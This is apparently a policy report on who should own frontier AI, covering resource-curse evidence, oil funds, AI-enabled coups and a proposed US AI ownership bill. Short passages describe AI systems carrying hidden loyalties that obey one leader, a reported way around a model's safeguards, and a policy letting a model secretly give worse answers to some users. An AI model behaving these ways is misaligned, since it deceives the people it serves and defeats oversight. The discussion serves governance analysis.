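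*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) puts the same idea in terms of incentives. Governments and large companies look after ordinary people partly because people bring in taxes or profits, and partly because people can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt. The title alludes to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from such resources, gains little by educating its people because it does not need to tax them.

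Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse for citizens than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries, and its rulers have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. A state funded by AI might need neither those people nor other industries.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much public welfare in an oil state can depend on the ruler. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had governed each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think such rulers spend on welfare when they believe it will keep them in power. Omanis got good public services without any power to choose their ruler,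 so universal provision doesn't require popular control. But a ruler who provides services to stay in power can stop when they no longer serve that purpose.

### What changes when machines do the work

Kulveit and colleagues consider three things that states get from their citizens: taxes, security and the daily work of the law.

If AI companies produced most of a country's output, its government would tax them instead of workers. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia gets 75%. Drago and Laine would treat a rise towards those levels as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

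Public ownership would move the United States toward being a rentier state. The $350 billion a year from Senator Sanders's fund would be small compared with the more than $5 trillion that the US government now collects, mostly from taxes on people's incomes and wages. But a basic income would require $3.2 trillion, more than half of that revenue, so a fund large enough to pay for one would move the country much further in that direction.

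A citizen dividend would make its recipients depend on the government, even though the government's own budget would not depend on the AI revenue it passed on. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when a state makes up for lost wages, it gains economic leverage over the people it pays. Someone who lives on a public dividend can't switch to another payer the way a worker who quarrels with an employer can look for another job.

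The second area is security. A government cannot antagonize its soldiers and police too much, or badly harm the communities they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the number of people whose refusal mattered. They would also make mass protest much less effective, since protest works partly by making a government doubt that its troops will obey.

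Clerks, inspectors and judges use discretion when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues accept that automating their work could reduce petty corruption and improve public services. But it would also remove people who might object to an unlawful instruction. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need another AI system to find out what the rules were.

This could happen without anyone planning it. A ministry may automate its benefits office to save money, and an army may automate because a rival country has done so. Each decision can be sensible, and people might be richer than ever while they lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the combined effect of such decisions.

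Pensioners complicate the economic part of the argument. Most no longer work, and they cost the state a great deal, yet democracies pay them generously, at least partly because they vote. People may not need to be productive for a government to look after them, as long as elections still decide who governs. But votes matter only if officials, police and soldiers will act against a leader who ignores the result. Automating security is therefore a greater danger to democracy than losing income tax revenue.

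### A faster route

A small group might also take power suddenly. A coup normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, and its leaders can never be sure who will join them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could reduce the need for such help in several ways. The AI systems that an army or government relied on might obey one leader instead of the law. Someone at the developer might give these systems a hidden loyalty that their users could not detect. Or a few people might keep for themselves systems far more capable than any that others could use.

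State ownership affects each of these risks differently. A head of government can most easily demand personal loyalty from systems that the state runs. Hidden loyalties are possible in any laboratory, public or private, where few outsiders can inspect the work. Exclusive access becomes more likely when a project is secret, as a national security project would be, but a private company can also keep its best model for itself.

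The three researchers would require AI systems in government to follow the law and refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them. They would also have independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the same capabilities so they can monitor one another. These safeguards all depend on someone outside the chain of command having the knowledge and the legal right to object.

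MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that agreements to share power are feasible only before very powerful AI arrives, because afterwards the strongest party may have no reason to sign. They suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries now and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

### Signs that the argument is right or wrong

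Most of this argument is about systems that nobody has built. No country has replaced most of its workers, soldiers or officials with AI, and no group has used AI to seize a government. There is historical evidence that states treat people better when the state needs them, but countries that need skilled workers also tend to be richer and have stronger courts, so it is hard to tell how much of the better treatment is due to that need.

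Several developments would make the argument more or less convincing.

| What to watch | Would strengthen the argument | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages | Taxes on wages remain the main source |
| Public spending | Governments cut schools and health care as wages fall | Voters win larger payments as wages fall |
| Police and armed forces | Machines replace the people who could refuse an order | Laws keep people in those roles, and governments obey them |
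| Access to AI | Developers keep much better systems than they release | The public gets comparable systems, and outsiders can inspect the rest |

The second row is the best test of the economic argument. Workers have received around 60% of US income for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A sharp fall would show that companies needed people less, but not that governments had stopped caring about them. If several democracies went through such a fall and expanded public services, the comparison with oil states would look much weaker.

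Kulveit and colleagues would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. A new owner would solve the problem of power passing to a few owners but not the problem of power passing to AI systems, and these figures would help tell the two apart.

### One project or several

A government could concentrate AI development by merging the leading laboratories or by closing all but one. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which mostly uses "western" to mean American, compares a single project with several in terms of racing, security and power.

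Competing companies have a reason to release models before their rivals do, even if that means neglecting safety. A single project would remove much of that pressure, though teams inside it might still race one another. Competition can also help safety, because rivals examine each other's systems and try to look more responsible. If companies keep competing, regulation could reduce some of the pressure to neglect safety.

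The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might gain a longer lead and be able to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a large American bureaucracy could waste the advantage. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to order a pause.

A central project could use the government's best security and would have fewer systems to defend. It would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew larger than the companies it replaced, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could instead set strict security standards for several companies and help them comply. Forethought does not reach a firm view on whether a central project would make theft more or less likely to succeed.

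It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. With no rival laboratory, fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect wrongdoing and the incentive to expose it. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also be closer to the president, who has limited time and could give one project much more attention than five.

Congress could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought considers such a rule weaker than real competition. A company that refuses to sell a good product loses customers to its rivals, while a state monopoly could stop selling as soon as the policy changed.

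Forethought says it is "very unclear" whether a single project would be better overall, but its best guess is that one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It says it could be wrong if a government proved unable to secure or regulate several laboratories, or if someone designed a central project with dependable checks. It also puts the risk of disaster from AI that escapes human control below 10%. Someone who thought that risk was much higher might reasonably prefer a single project.

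If five independent projects each had a 5% chance of building a system that causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23%. In reality, the projects would share many methods, so their risks would overlap and the total would be lower. With only one project, however, nobody else would have a comparable system to help contain the damage if it made a serious mistake.

Forethought also disputes the claim that centralization is inevitable. Rising training costs should reduce the number of developers, but if revenue is more than twice the cost of training, the market can support at least two. The government can protect its security interests through contracts, without merging the companies. If one company moved far ahead, the government could require it to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That would limit its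 lead but let it keep its newest system.

One compromise is for a central project to train and test the basic models and for several private companies to turn them into products. This resembles Schneier and Sanders's plan to separate public research from the utilities that serve users. The state would own the expensive part, and people could choose among the sellers. However, the central project could still cut off every seller, so the companies would need a legal right to the models.

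### A central government AI, or a few private ones

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objects to state control of AI. In a post reported by Ma, he compared a "central government AI" with a central bank digital currency, official electronic money that many conservatives fear the state could use to monitor and restrict spending. Sacks thinks an official AI would be worse because it could shape what people know as well as what they do. He predicts that it would rewrite history, put citizens under mass surveillance and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

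The last of these predictions is the most relevant to universal provision. A government that supplied income, tutoring and medical advice through one system could withhold all of them from a critic at once. A hostile official can misuse existing benefit systems too, but separate offices with their own records and appeals make it harder to punish someone through all of them. A public AI service would need similar divisions. Sacks's warning applies much less to a small non-voting stake, which would give the government no say over what an AI system tells people.

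Private control also has dangers. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a few companies already decide who can work on the most advanced AI. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and universities whose research made the technology possible can barely get access to it. His main example is an Anthropic policy under which a model could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski writes that "good intentions are not a governance system" and objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

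The complaints worked in that case, and customers can often switch to another company, but neither they nor the public can vote out the person in charge. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders. A president at least has to face voters, a free press and a legislature.

Companies can also gain power over the government. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence public policy and public opinion. An AI company could have far more money, and officials might rely on its product for advice on the laws that regulate it. If its taxes funded a large part of the state, ministers would hesitate to confront it. Drago and Laine expect successful AI laboratories to have economic power that only states have had until now.

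This is a good argument for limiting private power, but it supports state ownership only if the state would be less dangerous than a private owner. A president who controlled an AI monopoly would have the company's power as well as the police and the army. Voters' ability to remove a president is a strong answer to this concern today, but it would be weaker if that president could use AI to make elections meaningless.

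Konwinski wants a third option, a research commons in which scientists from many institutions could work at the frontier with public and charitable money. He concedes that it would not match the largest companies' budgets, but it could still give outsiders enough knowledge to check what the companies and the government say about their systems, a check that would be useful under any form of ownership.

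### State power over companies it does not own

A government can intervene in frontier AI even when private companies own it. In June 2026, the Trump administration twice restricted who could use a leading model, although it owned no shares in either developer.

The first order reached Anthropic by letter on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented.

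The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, and said the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government's evidence is not public, so it is hard to judge whether the order was justified. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

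Before those controls ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each company, whereas OpenAI says only that it shared their participation with the government. OpenAI planned a wider release within weeks and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

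The arrangement was formally voluntary. An executive order signed that month invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before trusted partners received them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that Sam Altman accepted the need for safety tests but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Tom's Hardware reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned him against a release without approval. Lutnick's department had shut down a competitor's best models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order.

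These powers may be necessary, because a model that helps people break into computer systems can do harm long before a court or legislature could act. Both restrictions were also short. But the same powers would let an administration reward friendly companies and punish critics, and the public would struggle to tell a real security concern from a pretext.

An independent company can refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, the standard that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set for all its AI contracts in a January memorandum, according to Lawfare. Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract, refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department ordered its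 offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in defence work, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

Anthropic challenged the decision under two laws, and the courts split. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude under that law by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but contractors still faced the restrictions in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

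The company acted like a soldier or official who refuses an order. The consequences were severe, but neither court ordered it to drop its limits. If the government had owned the laboratory, the Pentagon would have been negotiating with another part of the same government. Staff could have objected or resigned, but no separate company could have sued.

This is the best recent evidence that separate ownership can restrain a government. The restraint is limited, because a government can look for another supplier and a company's new managers could abandon its principles. A law against mass surveillance by AI would bind every supplier and the government.

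### Who could stop a misuse?

A president might want to use AI against political opponents, or the people who run a laboratory might want to use it to gain power for themselves. Considering both kinds of misuse helps to compare the forms of ownership.

| Ownership | Who could stop the president | Who could stop the laboratory's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| One state laboratory | Courts, Congress and staff who refuse | The president, Congress and the courts |
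| A few private companies | The same, and any company that refuses | Regulators, courts, staff and rival companies |
| Public shares without votes in several companies | The same as with private companies | The same as with private companies |
| Half of the votes in several companies | Courts, Congress and staff, and companies whose public directors are independent | Public directors, as well as regulators, courts, staff and rivals |

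A state monopoly is the most dangerous arrangement if the president misuses AI, because there is no rival system or separate owner to limit the president's power. It offers better protection against an ambitious laboratory chief, whom the government could dismiss. That protection disappears if the two work together, which they would have more opportunity to do than the heads of several competing companies.

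If a few private companies control frontier AI, more people can say no to an attempt to use it to take over the state, but they may not be enough to stop it. The companies could all accept the same government contract, or one could grow too powerful for the others to restrain. Regulators cannot stop a plan they don't know about, so this arrangement works best with inspections and legal protection for staff who report wrongdoing.

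Non-voting shares would change little of this. They suit people who want the public to receive income without adding much to the government's power, but they would do nothing about a founder who already has too much power.

With half of the votes, public directors could check a company's founders by learning of dangerous plans early and trying to block them. But under Senator Sanders's bill, one commission would choose these directors for every large AI company. If a president controlled that commission, half of each board would answer to the president, even though the companies remained nominally separate. The protection therefore depends on how independent the commission is, and so partly on who can dismiss its members.

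Congress could reduce the danger by giving each AI company a different public shareholder, with its own members and appointment rules. Meade's imaginary island had a similar arrangement, investing its public wealth through competing trusts. The public would still own half of every company, but a president who wanted to direct them all would have to win over each shareholder separately.

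## What oil funds show about shared wealth and political power

Supporters of a public AI fund cite Norway and Alaska, which turned oil into lasting public wealth. People who fear that rulers with AI will no longer need their citizens cite oil states whose people cannot remove their rulers. Researchers have tested the link between oil and democracy across more than a hundred countries, and the Norwegian and Alaskan funds have existed for decades.

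### Does oil make countries less democratic?

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term rentier state its modern meaning. He observed that a government with oil income could grow without taxing its people and use the money to bribe interest groups and coerce dissidents. Later scholars reversed the slogan of the American Revolution to "no representation without taxation", as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

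Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He gave each country a democracy score from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's democracy score five years earlier. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose 1.5 points. Metals and ores had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming income goes to many private producers and not directly to the state.

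Oil did more harm to democracy in poor countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points over five years if its income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 if its income per person was $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Countries such as Kuwait and Denmark differ in much more than oil, which makes it hard to isolate oil's effect by comparing them. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with its own past, which removes the effect of permanent differences such as geography. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

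In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to track resource income and democracy over time in 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose in only eight of them. The two rose together in 19 countries, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

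Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion. They accepted that the oil states had become somewhat more democratic, but pointed out that countries without oil had democratized much more. They also objected that countries produced very little oil for most of the two centuries. No country produced $100 worth per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profit until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

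Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it.

Supporters of nationalizing AI should take this result seriously, because the harm appears around the time the money moved from companies to governments. But oil prices also rose steeply in the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalization was the cause. The effect is also modest. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation over time in oil-producing countries' democracy scores after 1984.

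Later research has mostly narrowed the claim. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which found a negative effect overall. Ross concludes that oil mainly helps existing autocracies survive, while its effect on democracies is unsettled because so few have much oil. Smith and Waldner think any political curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped some new democracies elsewhere survive. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found signs of a curse when they did not account for countries' existing democratic institutions.

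The United States is already a democracy, so this research gives little reason to expect that income from an AI fund would end democracy there. There is better evidence for a smaller risk, that windfalls help elected officials stay in office. Ross's review describes studies that found this effect in local politics in the United States, Brazil and Argentina. In Brazil, windfalls from the federal government also increased corruption and attracted less educated candidates for mayor. A president who could announce a large AI dividend shortly before an election would have a similar advantage over challengers.

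### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected dividend

Alaska received $900 million from a sale of drilling leases in 1969 and spent it within a few years. In 1976, with much more oil money on the way, voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties and similar payments must go into it. The state can invest this principal but cannot spend it without another constitutional amendment, as the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) explains. The legislature can spend the investment income.

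The legislature's first plan for a citizen dividend would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the right to equal treatment, so since payments began in 1982, each year's dividend has been the same for every eligible resident.

State law set out a formula for the dividend. It adds up the fund's income over five years, takes 21% of the total and divides half of that among the recipients. For example, if the fund earned $4 billion in each of five years, the total would be $20 billion and $2.1 billion would go to dividends, or about $3,200 for each of 650,000 recipients. Using five years of income reduces the effect of a bad year in the markets.

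In 2016, when low oil prices had left a large gap in the state budget, the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends under the formula. Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it. Each recipient got $1,022 instead of about $2,000, so a family of four lost nearly $4,000.

One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to make the dividend automatic and exempt from a veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in 2017. The framers of the state constitution had called earmarked revenue "a fiscal evil" because it takes spending decisions away from elected officials. The court held that the amendment made an exception only for money going into the fund. The legislature must still vote to appropriate money from the fund, and the governor can veto that appropriation.

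Lawmakers have since abandoned the formula as unaffordable, and the dividend is often one of the last items they settle in budget talks, according to Fortune (2025). The table shows the payment per person in selected years.

| 1982 | 2016 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,022 | $992 | $3,284 | $1,312 | $1,702 | $1,000 | $1,200 |

The 1982 payment would be worth about $3,300 in today's money, and the old formula would have paid about $3,800 in 2025, according to the Juneau Empire. The 2026 payment is a $1,000 dividend plus $200 of energy relief, which the state could afford because the war with Iran had raised oil prices, KSTK (2026) reports. The state House had wanted a $1,500 dividend. That would have cost $992 million instead of $674 million, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division.

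Alaska's government now keeps most of what the legislature withdraws from the fund. In 2024 the regular dividend was a quarter of the withdrawal, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024). Alaska has no personal income tax, so cutting the dividend is one of the easiest ways to balance the budget. It is also one of the harshest, because poor residents, including children, lose as much as rich ones.

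Supporters of citizen dividends often expect recipients to vote to defend the payments. Alaskans have received a dividend every year for more than four decades, which suggests voters have some power over it, but they have not been able to protect its size. Senator Sanders's bill would leave the yearly payments just as vulnerable to cuts, because Congress would have to appropriate the money.

Alaska also provides the best evidence on whether a permanent dividend makes people stop working. In a 2022 study, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. They found that the dividend had no significant effect on overall employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less while recipients' spending created jobs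 in local businesses.

This is encouraging for a dividend of $1,000 or $2,000 a year, but that is too little to live on. A payment large enough to replace a wage could have a bigger effect on work, and the American trial of $1,000 a month reduced the share of people who were working or looking for work.

### How Norway keeps its fund at a distance

Norway's fund is much larger, at more than $2 trillion, or about $360,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*). The state collects the money mainly from its own stakes in oil fields and a 78% tax on oil companies' profits.

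Norway's parliament votes each year, as part of the budget, to use some of the fund for public spending, including health care, schools and pensions, rather than paying citizens a dividend. Under a political guideline from 2001, the government should spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the principal lasts. Politicians first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The guideline lets governments spend more in a recession and less in a boom. At 3%, a $2 trillion fund provides $60 billion a year, or about $10,700 per person in Norway. That is slightly more than the $9,400 per resident that an American basic income would cost.

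The fund invests only outside Norway. This keeps oil money from overheating a small economy and stops ministers from using the fund to rescue a local factory or reward a friendly business. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, spread over thousands of companies, and cannot hold more than 10% of the votes in any one of them. It votes its shares but rarely decides the outcome. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk potentially worth $1 trillion, which shareholders approved.

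Senator Sanders cites Norway as a model for his bill, but his fund would work quite differently.

| | Norway's fund | Sanders's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Value per resident | About $360,000 | About $20,500 |
| Investments | Shares, bonds and property in many countries | One industry |
| Votes in a single company | At most 10% | 50% |
| Yearly spending | About 3% of the fund | 5% of the fund |
| Who approves the spending | Parliament | Congress |
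| Control over domestic companies | None | Extensive |

Norway's fund also moves money out of the industry that supplies it. If oil became worthless, Norwegians would still own shares in banks, drug companies and software firms around the world. A fund of AI shares could diversify in this way only by selling many of them, which would leave it with fewer votes in the AI companies. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) sees a similar contradiction between spending the proceeds of AI shares and using the shares to regulate the companies.

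A country can also share in the gains from AI by buying shares at the market price, as Norway's oil fund has done with Nvidia, Microsoft and other foreign technology companies. Norwegians profit when these companies do well. But a country needs savings to copy this, and the United States government has large debts instead.

### What was missing at 1MDB

The Malaysian government set up the state investment company 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) in 2009. According to the US Justice Department, officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from it over the next six years. They spent some of the money on luxury homes, a yacht and a share in the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*.

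1MDB shows what can happen when one politician controls a state fund, although it was not an oil fund and raised most of its money by borrowing. Najib Razak chaired its board of advisers while serving as both prime minister and finance minister. The company's rules required his written approval for its most important decisions. When the scandal became public in 2015, he replaced the attorney general, whose office was investigating it. His government then classified the auditor general's report as secret.

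Malaysia needed someone with access to the accounts whom Najib could not dismiss or silence. Norway divides control of its oil fund. The finance ministry sets the investment rules, the central bank manages the money, and a council that parliament appoints supervises the bank. The fund also publishes a list of its investments, so journalists and foreign researchers can check them.

Malaysian voters removed Najib's coalition from power in 2018, and the courts later convicted him. Elections and courts worked, but only after most of the money had gone. If a fund of AI shares had similar weaknesses, a corrupt leader could gain both money and influence over the AI companies, and might then be harder to vote out.

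### How far AI resembles oil

Governments can tax oil heavily because it can't be moved to another country. Companies keep drilling in Norway despite the 78% tax because the oil is there and they can deduct their costs. An AI company, however, can build its next data centre in another country, and its researchers can move. Its main product also loses value within months, so it needs investors to pay for a new one. A government that treated AI companies like oil fields could end up owning half of a declining business.

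AI might be less dangerous to democracy than oil because it is hard to produce. Kurtz's *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* finds that only "easy oil" may be a curse. Oil that is harder to produce is not linked to less democracy, and in extreme cases it may go with slightly more. A plausible explanation is that a ruler who needs skilled engineers and patient investors has to offer them reliable laws. Frontier AI currently depends on both groups. It would become more like easy oil if AI systems took over the research and the state could pay for the data centres from those systems' earnings.

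Oil states usually earn their economic rent from foreign buyers, but American AI companies sell much of their product at home. If a public fund pushed those companies to charge more, Americans would pay part of the increase as customers. They might notice high prices more readily than waste in a distant oil company, which could give them a reason to hold the government to account.

Irwin and colleagues compare a state that depends on AI taxes to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where they say most citizens live in abject poverty. That is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens receive extensive public services but lack power over the government.

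The biggest difference between AI and oil is that a ruler might use frontier AI itself to watch people and write propaganda, while oil only provides money to pay for police and informers. Studies of oil states therefore cannot measure the danger of a ruler using AI in this way.

Norway and Alaska are therefore good evidence that a democracy can save a windfall and share the income. They provide very little evidence about a government that owns half the votes in the companies whose systems its citizens use every day, because neither fund holds a comparable stake.

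### Did good institutions or shared wealth come first?

Norway, Botswana and Alaska all had democratic institutions before they had resource wealth. Norway had a working parliament, independent courts and an honest civil service long before its first major oil discovery in 1969, and it passed the law that created its fund in 1990. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) points out that Botswana was also a democracy when it found large diamond deposits in 1967, and neither country became less democratic afterwards. Alaska already had elections, courts and a constitution that limited its politicians when its oil wealth arrived.

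A country does not need institutions as strong as Norway's to avoid a collapse. Botswana avoided one even though it had been independent for only a year when diamonds were found there in 1967. Its democracy was then roughly as strong as Guyana's was when ExxonMobil found oil off the Guyanese coast in 2015.

Guyana is a useful test because it created its fund in 2019, before it had received much oil money. The government consulted international financial institutions and set strict spending limits. Two years later a new government loosened the limits and created a board of directors that it appointed itself. In 2024 it raised the limits again and announced free university tuition, lower electricity bills and a one-off cash grant of $1,000. These policies may well have helped people, but the fund's rules had not restrained a government with a majority in parliament.

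Guyana's democracy has weakened, but Swenson and Schmoll do not blame oil. The worst crisis began in 2018, when the government lost a confidence vote and delayed the election that should have followed. After losing that election in 2020, it refused to leave office for five months. Most of their interviewees thought that oil might have given politicians another reason to cling to power, but that the main causes were a weak commitment to democratic procedures and deep distrust between communities and parties. Swenson and Schmoll also blame the winner-take-all presidency. They found no sign that the government had used oil money to build a large security force or put much of the population on the public payroll. Their conclusions rest partly on 11 interviews and cover only the first years of the boom, so oil's effects could still appear later.

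Swenson and Schmoll suggest that careful rules for oil funds may result from responsible politics rather than cause it. They quote an earlier study's remark that such funds "may work only when they are not needed". East Timor supports part of their argument, because its democracy grew stronger even though it spent far more of its oil fund than the rules allowed.

Alaska shows that this is a little too pessimistic. Its legislators have often been short of money and had good reason to spend the principal, but the constitution has stopped them for 50 years. They could change the dividend formula by a simple vote, and they dropped it when it became inconvenient. A rule can restrain politicians if it is hard to change and the courts enforce it, but that requires courts that politicians obey, which a fund cannot create.

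The cases suggest that good institutions make it possible to share wealth safely. None of these countries gained an independent court or an honest parliament because it set up a fund. The sample is small, and shared wealth may also help keep a democracy stable, as Smith and Waldner's work suggests. But a country that hopes a public AI fund will repair its politics has no clear precedent.

The United States would start with much stronger institutions than Guyana or Malaysia had, but it would find it hard to copy Alaska's best protection, a constitutional amendment. Amending the federal constitution requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A national AI fund would almost certainly rest on an ordinary law, so a later Congress and president could sell the shares, change who controls their votes or spend the principal.

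## Who would decide how the gains are shared

Someone has to cast a public AI fund's votes in the companies, decide how much the fund pays out, and choose who receives the money. Different people can make these decisions. Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4825, gives the votes to an appointed commission and leaves the payments and the choice of recipients to Congress.

### The commission that would cast the votes

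Under the U.S. Senate bill, the president would appoint the commission's seven members with the Senate's consent, but only from lists that congressional leaders draw up. The bill reserves five seats for people with a particular background or role.

| Seat | Who draws up the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
| Representative of labour | Senate majority leader |
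| Manager of a pension fund, endowment or similar fund | Speaker of the House |
| Specialist in AI | Senate majority leader |
| Specialist in privacy | Speaker of the House |
| Representative of public safety or national security | Senate majority leader |

For the five specialized seats, the leaders must consult the senior member of each party on the relevant committee, but they do not have to follow their advice. No more than four commissioners may belong to the same party. The other three could be independents, so the opposition has no guaranteed seat.

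The lists would restrain a president most when another party controlled Congress, and much less when the president's own party held both houses. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, so if the bill were law when they take control in January, their leaders would write every list and President Trump would have to choose from them. A leader could submit a single name, since the bill sets no minimum.

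Commissioners would serve five-year terms. The bill does not stagger the terms, so the first seven would end at about the same time, and whoever was president then could replace the whole commission.

The bill's conflict-of-interest rules would bar commissioners, their spouses and their dependents from owning shares in the AI companies it covers or sitting on their boards. Anyone who had worked for such a company in the previous two years could not join the commission, and commissioners could not work for one for five years after leaving. These rules would keep out many people who know the industry well. The bill would make recruitment even harder by paying commissioners a daily government rate and capping staff salaries slightly below it.

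The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and report each year on what happens inside the boardrooms. The clause on the annual report mistakenly covers commissioners who sit on company boards, although the bill bars them from doing so. The drafters presumably meant the directors whom the commission picks, and Congress could easily correct the error.

### Could the president dismiss the commissioners?

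Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used the same words in 1914 to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. On 29 June 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

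The case began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. The justices held, six to three, that he could dismiss them, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the agency's members. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to remove the officials who use it. The FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court.

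On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court treated the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, differently. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her case continued. The majority held that Congress may protect the governors from dismissal without cause, and that the president must give them notice and a chance to respond before dismissing them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority relied on the history of the country's early national banks. The government owned part of the first of these banks, but the bank's directors answered only to private shareholders.

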